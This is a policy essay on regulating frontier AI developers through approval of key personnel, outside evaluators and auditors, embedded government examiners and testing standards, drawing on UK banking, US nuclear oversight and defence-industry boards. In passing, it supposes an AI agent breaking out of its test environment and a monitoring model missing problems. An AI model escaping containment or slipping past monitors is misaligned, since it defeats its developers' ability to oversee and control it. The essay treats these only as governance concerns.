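# Regulating AI developers through control of their key personnel, evaluators and testing standards

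## Regulating a company through people and tests

In most regulation, a legislature or agency sets out what a company must do or prevent, and punishes it for disobeying. A government can also regulate a company through people and tests. It leaves most working decisions to the company but has a say in who may run it, who inspects it, and which tests its products must pass. Governments have long used versions of this approach in banking, nuclear power and aviation, and they are now trying parts of it on the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

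A regulator could try to prevent the theft of an AI model directly or indirectly. The model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A direct order might require the company to keep the file on machines with no internet connection. A regulator working indirectly would let the company design its own defences, but it could insist on approving the company's head of security, post one of its own staff in the building, or delay the model's release until outside specialists have tried and failed to steal the file. These measures would give the regulator influence over who chooses the defences, who inspects them and what standard they must meet.

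Inspectors need tests that can detect the hazard, as American meat inspection shows. Under statutes that go back to 1907, federal inspectors are continuously present in meat plants and examine carcasses by sight and smell. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how this "poke and sniff" method fell short against microbial contamination, which inspectors can rarely see or smell. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the points in its process where contamination could be controlled, set a limit at each point, monitor it, and keep records for the inspectors to read.

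### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, but exact definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. According to the National Law Review's summary, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

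An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester typically gives the model a set of questions or staged situations and studies the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. If the tester finds that the model is very good at hacking, the developer may train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public.

An *audit* is a check of a company's claims and controls against a stated standard, and it may include evaluations. An evaluation might find that a model writes working attack code in 30 attempts out of 100. An auditor would want to know whether the company ran the tests it had promised to run, and whether the safeguard it promised for a model of that ability is actually switched on. (Brundage and colleagues stretch "evaluation" to cover organisations as well as models. The narrower sense keeps the two jobs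 apart.)

An *evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that does either kind of work; an embedded evaluator has staff working inside the developer for weeks or months. An *examiner* is a government employee whom the regulator assigns to watch one company continuously. An examiner can resemble an embedded evaluator, but has legal powers, whereas an evaluator has only the rights its contract provides. *Supervision* is regulation that combines wide rights to information with discretion to act on it.

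### Why regulators turn to indirect control

Coglianese and Lazer help explain when a plain order is enough. A regulator can make rules about what a firm does (install this filter), the results (no more than this much in the river), or how the firm plans. Rules about what firms do suit an industry whose firms are similar and whose technology changes little. Rules about results suit an industry whose results the government can measure easily. When firms differ, the technology keeps changing and the results are hard to measure, both kinds of rule work badly, and firms have the greatest advantage in knowledge over the regulator. They think it makes sense to regulate planning and management in this case.

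Frontier AI fits that description closely. Measuring results is difficult, for example. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. The results that matter most are catastrophes, and a regulator cannot wait for several of them to calibrate its measurements. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by reference to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

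Rapid technical change has already undermined at least one carefully drafted rule. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations of computing power. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and from spending more computing time on each question. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that the smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also ask whether a regulator should count the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, and how it should treat a training run that fails and restarts from a checkpoint. Each question has several defensible answers, and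 a developer has an incentive to choose the one that keeps its model under the threshold.

They propose that characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, should trigger regulation, and that regulators should look at the company's procedures and activities as a whole. Regulation of this kind could easily extend to who runs the company and who inspects it. SB 53 partly follows this approach. It keeps the 10^26-operation threshold but adds a revenue test, and it requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

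This approach is practical because there are so few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier companies at five to ten, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight. A regulator overseeing eight companies can get to know each one's head of security, while one overseeing thousands would have to rely on a rule book.

One obvious objection is that a government that knows too little to write the rule may also know too little to choose the checker or to tell a good test from a bad one. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) warned that the information gap between governments and AI companies would widen, and that unpleasant surprises would then lead to hurried and badly informed laws. It proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. Indirect control still requires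 that capacity, though perhaps less of it than a detailed code would, and it gives officials a place to acquire it.

California's current approach relies partly on the hope of this kind of learning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which acting early risks locking in bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

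However, a badly placed duty can make companies learn less. Coglianese and Lazer consider a case in which the government requires firms to carry out any plans they make but does not require them to plan. Some firms will then stop planning, because any plan would bind them, and others will hide what they learned from planning. Likewise, if an AI developer is punished only for ignoring its own bad test results, the easiest way to avoid punishment is not to run the test.

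### Supervision, according to Wills

The legal scholar Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for applying supervision to AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which takes bank supervision as its model. Supervisors have rights to far more information than an ordinary audit covers. They can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff at any level and ask for more when something looks odd. They also have discretion to offer informal advice, demand a change in practice, delay a product or start enforcement proceedings.

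Officials need both information and the power to act, because without power they can only watch, and without information they will use their power on the wrong things. Wills also thinks discretion makes companies share more, since a company that cooperates can hope for more lenient treatment.

For AI, he would start with a law barring developers from certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Developers would then file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would follow up on anything that worried them. In the early years, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices among companies. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They could also find out about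 models that a company uses internally but has never announced, which a regime built around product launches would miss.

His example of a computing threshold is weak for the reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan give, but he could easily replace it with a spending threshold, which would serve the same purpose.

Wills is frank about the drawbacks:

- Wide discretion sits badly with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions.
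- Supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, a mild form of capture, especially when the companies pay far better than the state.
- Companies may not know how to comply, because flexibility for the regulator is uncertainty for everyone else.
- Overzealous supervisors could block useful innovations.
- Supervisors who hold company secrets become a target for hackers.

He adds that the scope of supervision tends to grow over time, which draws attention away from the most serious risks. He thinks none of these problems is fatal, but concedes that the outcome depends on how the regime is designed and whom it hires. This is a large concession, because hiring is where AI companies can most easily outbid a government. He answers that public service offers influence and real decisions to make, but that will persuade only some engineers.

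His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would limit supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation can meet the objective, the objective matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because disclosure laws such as SB 53 are barely a year old and may work better or worse than he expects.

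### Six questions for any arrangement

Bank examiners, private auditors and company engineers who sign off on a regulator's behalf all tend to be called "independent", but how each arrangement works is more informative than the label.

1. Who appoints the checker? A company that can choose among several may choose the mildest.
2. Who pays? A checker that lives on repeat business from one client has a reason to keep that client happy.
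3. What may the checker see? Testing the public version of a product reveals little about internal systems, or about what managers knew.
4. Who may publish? If the company controls publication, a bad finding may never leave the building.
5. Who can dismiss the checker, or quietly decline to renew the contract?
6. Who must act on a finding? A report that obliges nobody to do anything can be accurate, thorough and without effect.

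Much of the outside testing of frontier AI has been done on terms that favour the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind two new laws on evaluators, points to the conflict of interest in these contracts in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In a White House accord signed in September 2026, six technology companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary. Outsiders therefore have little way of telling whether today's evaluators shade their findings, though none of this shows that they do.

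### When a safety practice pays

The six questions matter because their answers change what it costs a company not to comply. The following inequality is the author's illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It follows the expected-penalty models that Coglianese and Lazer use, which go back to the economist Gary Becker. In these models, a firm compares the cost of complying with the penalty for not complying, multiplied by the chance of incurring that penalty.

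Let *c* be the cost of a safety practice. If the developer skips it, let *d* be the chance that a checker finds the shortfall, *r* the chance that the checker then reports it, *a* the chance that someone with power acts on the report, and *L* the loss to the developer that follows. The practice pays for itself when

*d* × *r* × *a* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the practice costs $20 million, *d* is 0.5, *r* is 0.8, *a* is 0.5 and *L* is $200 million. The expected loss from skipping it is $40 million, so a developer that cares only about money follows the practice. If the checker comes to depend on the developer's goodwill and *r* falls to 0.3 as a result, the expected loss drops to $15 million and the developer does better by skipping the practice, even though the inspections are just as thorough and the penalty is just as large. With these numbers, following the practice saves the developer money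 only if *r* is above 0.4.

Because the terms multiply, a higher value for one can offset a lower value for another, up to a point. With *r* at 0.3, a penalty of about $267 million would bring the developer back to break-even, but if *r* is zero, no penalty is large enough. Access mostly affects *d*. Appointment, payment and dismissal mostly affect *r*, as does the right to publish, which can also raise *a* by making a finding awkward to ignore. A duty to respond raises *a* directly.

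The developer can also spend money on looking safe. If *r* is again 0.8 and $2 million buys documents polished enough to cut *d* from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss falls to $8 million. The paperwork then costs $10 million, including the expected loss, against $20 million for the real practice. The original inequality still holds, but the company chooses the paperwork. A test that developers cannot pass with good documents alone is therefore very valuable to a regulator.

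The inequality leaves out three important factors: persuasion, learning and staff who care about safety for its own sake. An evaluator may convince a developer's engineers that they have missed something. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In an older example, a Massachusetts law required plants using large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

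The plants reported that figure themselves, and "at least some" could mean very little. The Massachusetts planning process was also meant to identify changes that made economic sense for the plant. Some AI safety work also benefits the company that does it. For example, a developer that guards its model against theft is protecting its own property. When the benefit goes mainly to people outside the company, learning about a problem gives the company less reason to pay for the fix, and more depends on the conscience of its staff or on the terms of the inequality.

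## Approving the people who run the company

A regulator can influence a company's leadership by requiring its approval before anyone takes a senior post, by making senior people personally liable for failures in their part of the business, or by appointing someone to the board. Britain combines approval and liability in its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The regime is ten years old, so there is a fair amount of evidence of its effects.

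Two UK regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the regime to a 2013 parliamentary commission, which concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The existing approval system made regulators vet so many people that they paid too little attention to those who made the big decisions.

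### How the UK regime works

A bank that wants to hire a chief operating officer must first satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", a test of competence, qualifications and character. It also collects references covering the past six years, so that someone with a bad record cannot quietly move to another firm. Then it applies to the regulators, who check the documents and interview some candidates (about 5% in the PRA's case). The law gives them three months to decide. According to FCA figures from April 2026, both regulators settle well over 90% of applications within two months.

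The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the new officer will answer for. Firms must assign certain responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a named person, and they keep a map showing how all the statements fit together. When supervisors find a problem, they can look up who is responsible for it. Sam Woods, the deputy governor in charge of the PRA, said in 2018 that the regulator would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of its priorities.

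Once in post, the officer has a duty of responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in the officer's area, the regulators can fine or ban the officer, but only if they can prove that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had wanted managers to prove that they *had* taken such steps, but the government abandoned that plan in 2015. FCA rules forbid the bank to pay the officer's fine.

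A much larger group below the senior managers does work that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employer, rather than the regulators, assesses them when they start and every year afterwards, and certifies that they are fit and proper.

### Few refusals and few punishments

In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. By then, more than four years into the regime, the PRA had never issued a formal rejection. Some of the withdrawals were probably refusals in effect, since a firm that expects a refusal can withdraw first, but others may have had nothing to do with the regulator. If all 98 were effectively refusals, the PRA turned away about 7% of candidates. Withdrawal spares the candidate embarrassment, but it also keeps outsiders from learning what standard the regulator applied.

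Punishment has been rarer still. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that the regulators took only one enforcement action in the regime's first seven years. They jointly fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA had opened 64 investigations by then, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer migration in 2018. TSB itself paid £48.5 million in penalties. Linklaters describes Abarca's fine as the first penalty for breaching the conduct rules written specially for senior managers.

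From 2022 to October 2024, the FCA acted in two cases against senior managers and closed 28 without action, according to FCA figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). Enforcement seems to have revived somewhat. In more recent data, Ashurst counts 45 new cases against individuals, including seven senior managers, three of them chief executives.

These odds are too low for the fear of a fine to explain much. From 2016 to 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, or five or six a year, while the firms it supervised had some 7,850 senior management posts, so a manager's expected fine was very small. Managers may dread the investigation itself, which can stall a career whatever the outcome, or they may behave differently once they are clearly responsible for a part of the business. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman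 and Brener, 2025), people who had worked under the regime seemed to think the lack of enforcement mattered little, except for the signal it sent.

### Did behaviour change?

The most favourable evidence comes from a PRA survey in which 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The respondents were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advised some caution about the result. Reid also notes, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, that the survey covered fewer than 10% of the firms the PRA regulates.

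Bank employees had less reason to give flattering answers. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked them each year whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This improvement was modest, and the regime may explain only part of it, because the survey covered a widening group of staff and had no comparison group. A survey of 60 senior managers by the trade association UK Finance, summarised by Mondaq, found more caution about risk at the top and less evidence of change further down.

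The record on pay and discipline is weaker. Between 2014 and 2018 firms reported cutting the variable pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious incidents, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more common. Firms also had to tell the regulator whenever they disciplined someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, which it called a modest number.

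*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports interviews with senior people in the industry. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them, while others described managers who called in lawyers early and avoided risk to protect themselves. Clearer records are ambiguous evidence of better decisions, because a manager who has to write down why a decision is safe may think harder about it or may just produce a file to show the regulator later. The PRA did find some improvements besides record-keeping, such as better handovers when one senior manager replaces another. None of this evidence measures whether banks had fewer serious failures as a result.

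### The reforms since 2025

The British government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. It opened a consultation in July 2025, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded that several of the legal requirements did not further improve governance or conduct. Annual certification attracted the most criticism. Large firms reported carrying out thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Most of the 58 responses came from firms and trade associations, which have an interest in lower costs, but a minority argued that certification gave staff below the top tier a sense of accountability.

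In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish certification. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) gives the FCA's estimate that the regime's annual cost to firms, £434.5 million, would fall by around 53%. Senior managers would keep their duty of responsibility, but for some posts the firm would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026) lists these posts, which include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees. These people check the executives, so it is odd to drop outside approval for them first. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable people could be appointed.

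None of the plan is final yet. Parts of it need a new law, and the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page showed the bill still in the House of Commons in late November. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027 and, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), final rules are expected in the second half of that year.

Britain is keeping named responsibilities and a personal duty for a few senior people, which still have broad support. It wants to drop the yearly certificates that employers issue to a very large group of their own staff, which most of those involved see as paperwork. This distinction is useful for a regulator of AI companies.

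### Reactor operators have to pass an exam

British regulators judge bankers mostly from documents, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests whether a person can do the job. Anyone who operates the controls of an American power reactor needs an operator's licence, and anyone who directs the operators needs a senior operator's licence.

Candidates sit a written exam with a pass mark of 80%. They also take an operating test, in which they respond to faults and emergencies on a control-room simulator and explain to examiners how they would carry out particular tasks around the plant. The licence lasts six years and is valid only for the plant or units it names. During that time operators retrain continuously, take an operating test every year and a written exam every two years, and have regular medical checks.

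A senior operator's licence also carries authority. A licensed senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its own licence conditions to protect the public, but only if a licensed senior operator approves, so the decision rests with someone whose competence the government has examined.

This model has two limits. The utility's chief executive needs no licence, so whoever sets the maintenance budget doesn't have to pass the exam. And an exam can only cover accidents that somebody has thought of. The operators on duty at Three Mile Island in 1979 held licences, yet they misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission that investigated found their training greatly deficient. Plants have since made far more use of simulators.

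An AI regulator would struggle to write an exam for a head of research, since experts disagree about the right answers. Narrower jobs would be easier to examine. An examiner could run a realistic drill for the person in charge of responding to a stolen model, or to an AI agent that has broken out of its test environment, and check whether that person knows which systems to shut down and has the authority to do it.

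### Government-approved directors

The American government has long shaped boards in the defence industry. A company under foreign ownership, control or influence cannot hold a security clearance for classified work until it has dealt with that influence to the government's satisfaction. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency usually handles this through a formal agreement. How much control the foreign owner gives up depends on how much it has and how sensitive the work is.

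Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps some seats on the board, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to proxy holders, normally three, who run the company almost independently of the owner. The owner keeps a say in only a few basic matters, such as a merger, a sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing. In both cases, the outside directors or proxy holders must be American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. The company proposes them and the agency approves them. They sit on a permanent security committee of the board and meet the agency every year to review how the agreement is working.

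Two features make this arrangement stronger than an ordinary independent directorship. The directors have a narrow job, keeping classified information and sensitive decisions away from the foreign owner, so it is fairly clear when they have failed. The agency can also withdraw the company's clearance, and the company would then lose its classified contracts.

There is little evidence about results. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of these contractors was sufficient. The agency then in charge did not systematically collect the information it needed to judge its own work. Even with approved directors, oversight depends on the regulator reading what they send and following up.

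### China's 1% stakes

Chinese authorities have used small shareholdings to get board seats at internet companies. In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. One of the three was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That August, Reuters reported that the purchase came with a board seat, which went to an official named Wu Shugang.

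Weibo, a Chinese social network listed in New York, has given the clearest account of the rights that come with such a stake. It disclosed to American investors that a state-backed firm had taken 1% of one of its subsidiaries in 2020. The firm could appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. An ordinary 1% shareholder would have no such rights, which is why people call these stakes "golden shares".

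Far less is known about how officials have used these powers. TikTok told American senators in 2022 that the ByteDance subsidiary needed the state investor to obtain a news licence in China, and that the stake had no bearing on ByteDance's business elsewhere. The Chinese state could control content well before it held any shares. In 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app, and ByteDance's founder apologised publicly and promised to increase its content-screening staff from 6,000 to 10,000. Because the state already had this much power from outside the company, it is hard to tell what one director adds. Most plausibly, the director gives the state earlier information and a chance to object before a decision instead of punishing the company afterwards.

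The defence agreements and the Chinese stakes both give the state a say over who sits on the board, but the directors do different jobs. An American outside director must have no ties to the company or its foreign owner, and protects a defined set of secrets. The Chinese director represents the state, and the role covers the full range of the state's interest in what people read.

Democratic governments can also use a power beyond the narrow purpose it was created for. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a golden share on grounds of national security. Within months, the share had become a tool of employment policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the commerce secretary had threatened to use it to stop U.S. Steel from winding down work at a plant in Illinois, and the company changed its plans.

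### Proposals for AI companies

AI policy has so far adopted only the mildest parts of these models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for carrying out their safety protocol. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to allocate responsibility for severe risks across the organisation. Anthropic has had a "Responsible Scaling Officer" under its own safety policy since 2023, but it chose the officer itself. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a newer proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework.

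Naming an officer is much weaker than approving one. A government that wanted to go further could follow the British model and require its approval for perhaps six posts at each company: the chief executive and the heads of training, security, safety testing, internal use of new models and public release. Each person would have a statement of responsibilities, so that after an incident nobody could claim that a committee was responsible for the decision to deploy a model.

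Personal liability has met more resistance. Earlier versions of SB 1047 relied on statements developers made under penalty of perjury, but the bill's author removed the criminal penalties in August 2024 after the industry objected. SB 53 fines the company and does not penalise its executives. This is a significant gap, because a company with billions in revenue can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), credits the British regime with discouraging this attitude. Unlike a fine on the company, a ban from the industry directly affects the person who made the decision.

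Other proposals concern lower-level staff with access to a model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would want to copy. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended that developers give fewer people access and set up programmes against insider threats. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went much further, calling for government security clearances and constant monitoring.

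### The small pool of qualified people

Few people can run a frontier training programme or defend one against a foreign intelligence service, and they can choose where to work. If approval is slow or the liability frightens them, some will go elsewhere. British experience partly supports this worry. When the regime began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that it was putting some bankers off senior posts. Firms told the Treasury that it still deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. But Hickman and Brener were surprised to find a general view that the regime had done little harm to recruitment. Their interviewees also did not support stories of candidates demanding "danger money".

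The number of approvals would also be manageable. Eight companies with six approved posts each would have 48 in total, while the PRA handles more than a thousand applications a year. Speed matters more in AI than in finance, because three months can be most of a leading model's life, so a regulator would need to allow temporary appointments. Britain already lets financial firms cover a gap for 12 weeks without approval and proposes to extend this to 18.

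Avoidance seems to me a harder problem than scarcity. Business Recorder also described powerful bankers who played down their importance to stay outside the rules. In an AI company, the person with the most influence over what gets trained may be a researcher with no senior title. A regulator would have to define the posts it approves by the power to authorise a training run or a release, and then check that the people named on paper are the ones who hold that power.

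### Loyalty tests

"Fit and proper" is a vague phrase, and a government could use it to keep out critics. The danger is greatest with security clearances. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump also ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at Krebs's employer. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), American courts have been very reluctant to review the merits of such decisions. If work on frontier models required a clearance, the president could remove an inconvenient safety researcher or executive with little explanation.

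Clearances would also exclude much of the workforce, because they are generally open only to American citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States.

Nuclear power offers a better model here too. Anyone seeking unescorted access to a plant's protected areas must pass checks of their identity, work history, finances and criminal record, and a psychological assessment. The utility carries out the checks to the Commission's standard, citizenship is not a condition, and anyone refused can ask for a review. When the regulator refuses to approve an executive, British law requires it to give formal notice and allows an appeal to a tribunal. That protection does little for a candidate whose firm withdraws the application after a discouraging phone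 call from the regulator. An AI regulator should therefore have to publish how many applications firms withdraw, and record its reasons whenever it advises against a candidate.

These safeguards would make abuse harder but not impossible. A government willing to ignore its own criteria can do a lot of damage with a power of approval, which is a good reason to keep the list of posts short and the grounds for refusal specific.

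### One officer to blame

A named safety officer can end up taking the blame for someone else's decision. The officer signs the framework, the chief executive releases the model anyway, and after a disaster the officer's signature is on record. The only person fined over TSB's failed migration was its chief information officer. He ran the technology, but a single department rarely makes decisions of that size alone.

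The British regime covers the whole top team, including the chief executive and the chairs of the main board committees. A proposal that names only one officer lacks this protection. Liability should go to whoever has the power to decide, and an officer who answers for safety should have the authority to stop a release, much as a senior reactor operator has authority in the control room. Without that authority, the officer can do little more than advise. Such an officer could appeal over the chief executive to the independent board committees that companies promised in the White House accord.

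Responsibility becomes harder to enforce as AI systems do more of the work, even when it is assigned to the right person. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Mills Review finds that accountability is under strain where an AI system acts on its own within set limits and people only monitor it. It may be clear which manager is responsible, but it is difficult to show that the manager had meaningful control, and therefore to say what reasonable steps the manager should have taken. AI developers will run into this problem sooner than banks because they increasingly use their own models for research and for checking other models. A head of safety who relies on one model to monitor another needs to know how often the monitoring model misses something, and a regulator could reasonably treat a failure to find out as a breach of duty.

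## Government examiners inside the company

A regulator that approves a chief executive judges the person before they start the job. Some governments monitor what the company does afterwards by assigning officials to a single firm for years at a time. American banks and nuclear plants have had such examiners for decades, and Soviet arms factories had them under Stalin.

### What an examiner does

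Most of an examiner's job at a large bank is reading internal risk reports, audit findings and board papers, some of which arrive daily. Examiners also sit in on some of the bank's meetings and hold regular ones of their own with its managers, from directors down to specialists. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives an example of a question examiners ask whose answer a standard form would never collect: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

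An examiner who finds a problem usually raises it first with the manager responsible. If it is serious, the examiner writes it up for a superior at the agency, who decides whether to make it a formal finding with a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the agency can go to the board, lower the company's rating or start enforcement proceedings. Examiners rarely order anything on their own authority. Their presence makes it more likely that someone notices a shortfall, but whether anyone acts on it depends mostly on their superiors at the agency.

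### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactor operators, used to travel to plants from five offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Is It Working* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). From 1974 to 1976 the agency tried basing inspectors at or near the reactors. Its staff then compared five options, from no change to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day, and recommended full-time inspectors at the plant. This history comes from *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's executive director for its commissioners.

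The first 20 resident inspectors started in 1978. According to NRC figures from the time, there were 40 by September 1979, short of the goal of 49 partly because the accident at Three Mile Island had drawn staff away. The accident also led the agency to expand the programme faster. Every operating site had residents by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

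Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC counted about 150 residents in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook, watches a test or repair of important equipment, and checks that the plant has fixed the problems it listed. Residents also receive safety complaints from plant employees, who may find it easier to talk to a familiar inspector than to write to Washington.

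Residents usually live near the plant, which creates a risk that they will befriend its staff. The agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships. It also limits how long they can stay, and has changed that limit several times.

| From | Longest normal stay at one plant | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
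| Start of the programme | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover, as inflation and mortgage rates made moving expensive |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | A GAO warning that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1997 | 7 years | Saving money on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling the posts |

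The extensions were mostly for financial or recruitment reasons. Callan credited the five-year limit with helping to keep inspectors objective, but he gave no data. Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025), a memorandum from the Commission's secretary, gives the reason for the latest change. The agency's staff argued that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog. The watchdog had earlier criticised the NRC for having two inconsistent sets of guidance on the seven-year limit, because it thought the inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

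For much of the programme's history, inexperience may have been a bigger problem than familiarity. In November 1997 the average resident had been at the current plant for only 1.4 years, and the average senior resident for 2.1. The GAO had found that it took one to two years to learn a plant properly. In the 1997 fiscal year, 39 residents (22%) left the programme, and 17 of them left the agency. Almost no one inside the NRC applied for vacancies, although residents earned more than colleagues on the ordinary pay scale. New recruits often arrived at a plant within six months of joining and finished their qualifications on the job.

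### What the residents catch

There is little good evidence on what resident inspectors add. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found things the plants had missed, including some significant safety problems (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). But the remark was about inspectors in general, and it came from someone whose colleagues' work was under threat.

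The best-known problem that resident inspectors missed was at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. A 2004 GAO report found that NRC staff had known about several symptoms, such as rust that kept clogging air filters, but had not recognised what they meant. More access would not have helped much, because the inspectors needed someone who could tell that the rust was a sign of damage to the lid.

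An agency can also fail to act on its own inspectors' findings. A complaint to the NRC's Office of the Inspector General alleged that an NRC supervisor was suppressing violations that inspectors had identified. The office did not substantiate the allegation, and found cases in which the supervisor had come to agree with the inspector. However, one of the disputed violations had been reported as an "observation", and the plant had not resolved it when the investigation ended. The office saw no safety concern in that instance.

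In 2026 the NRC decided to cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, by its own estimate. The agency said it kept two resident inspectors at each plant and will have them take over some of the visiting teams' work. Resources for security inspections will fall by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes the agency's view that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections brought "very few findings or safety benefits".

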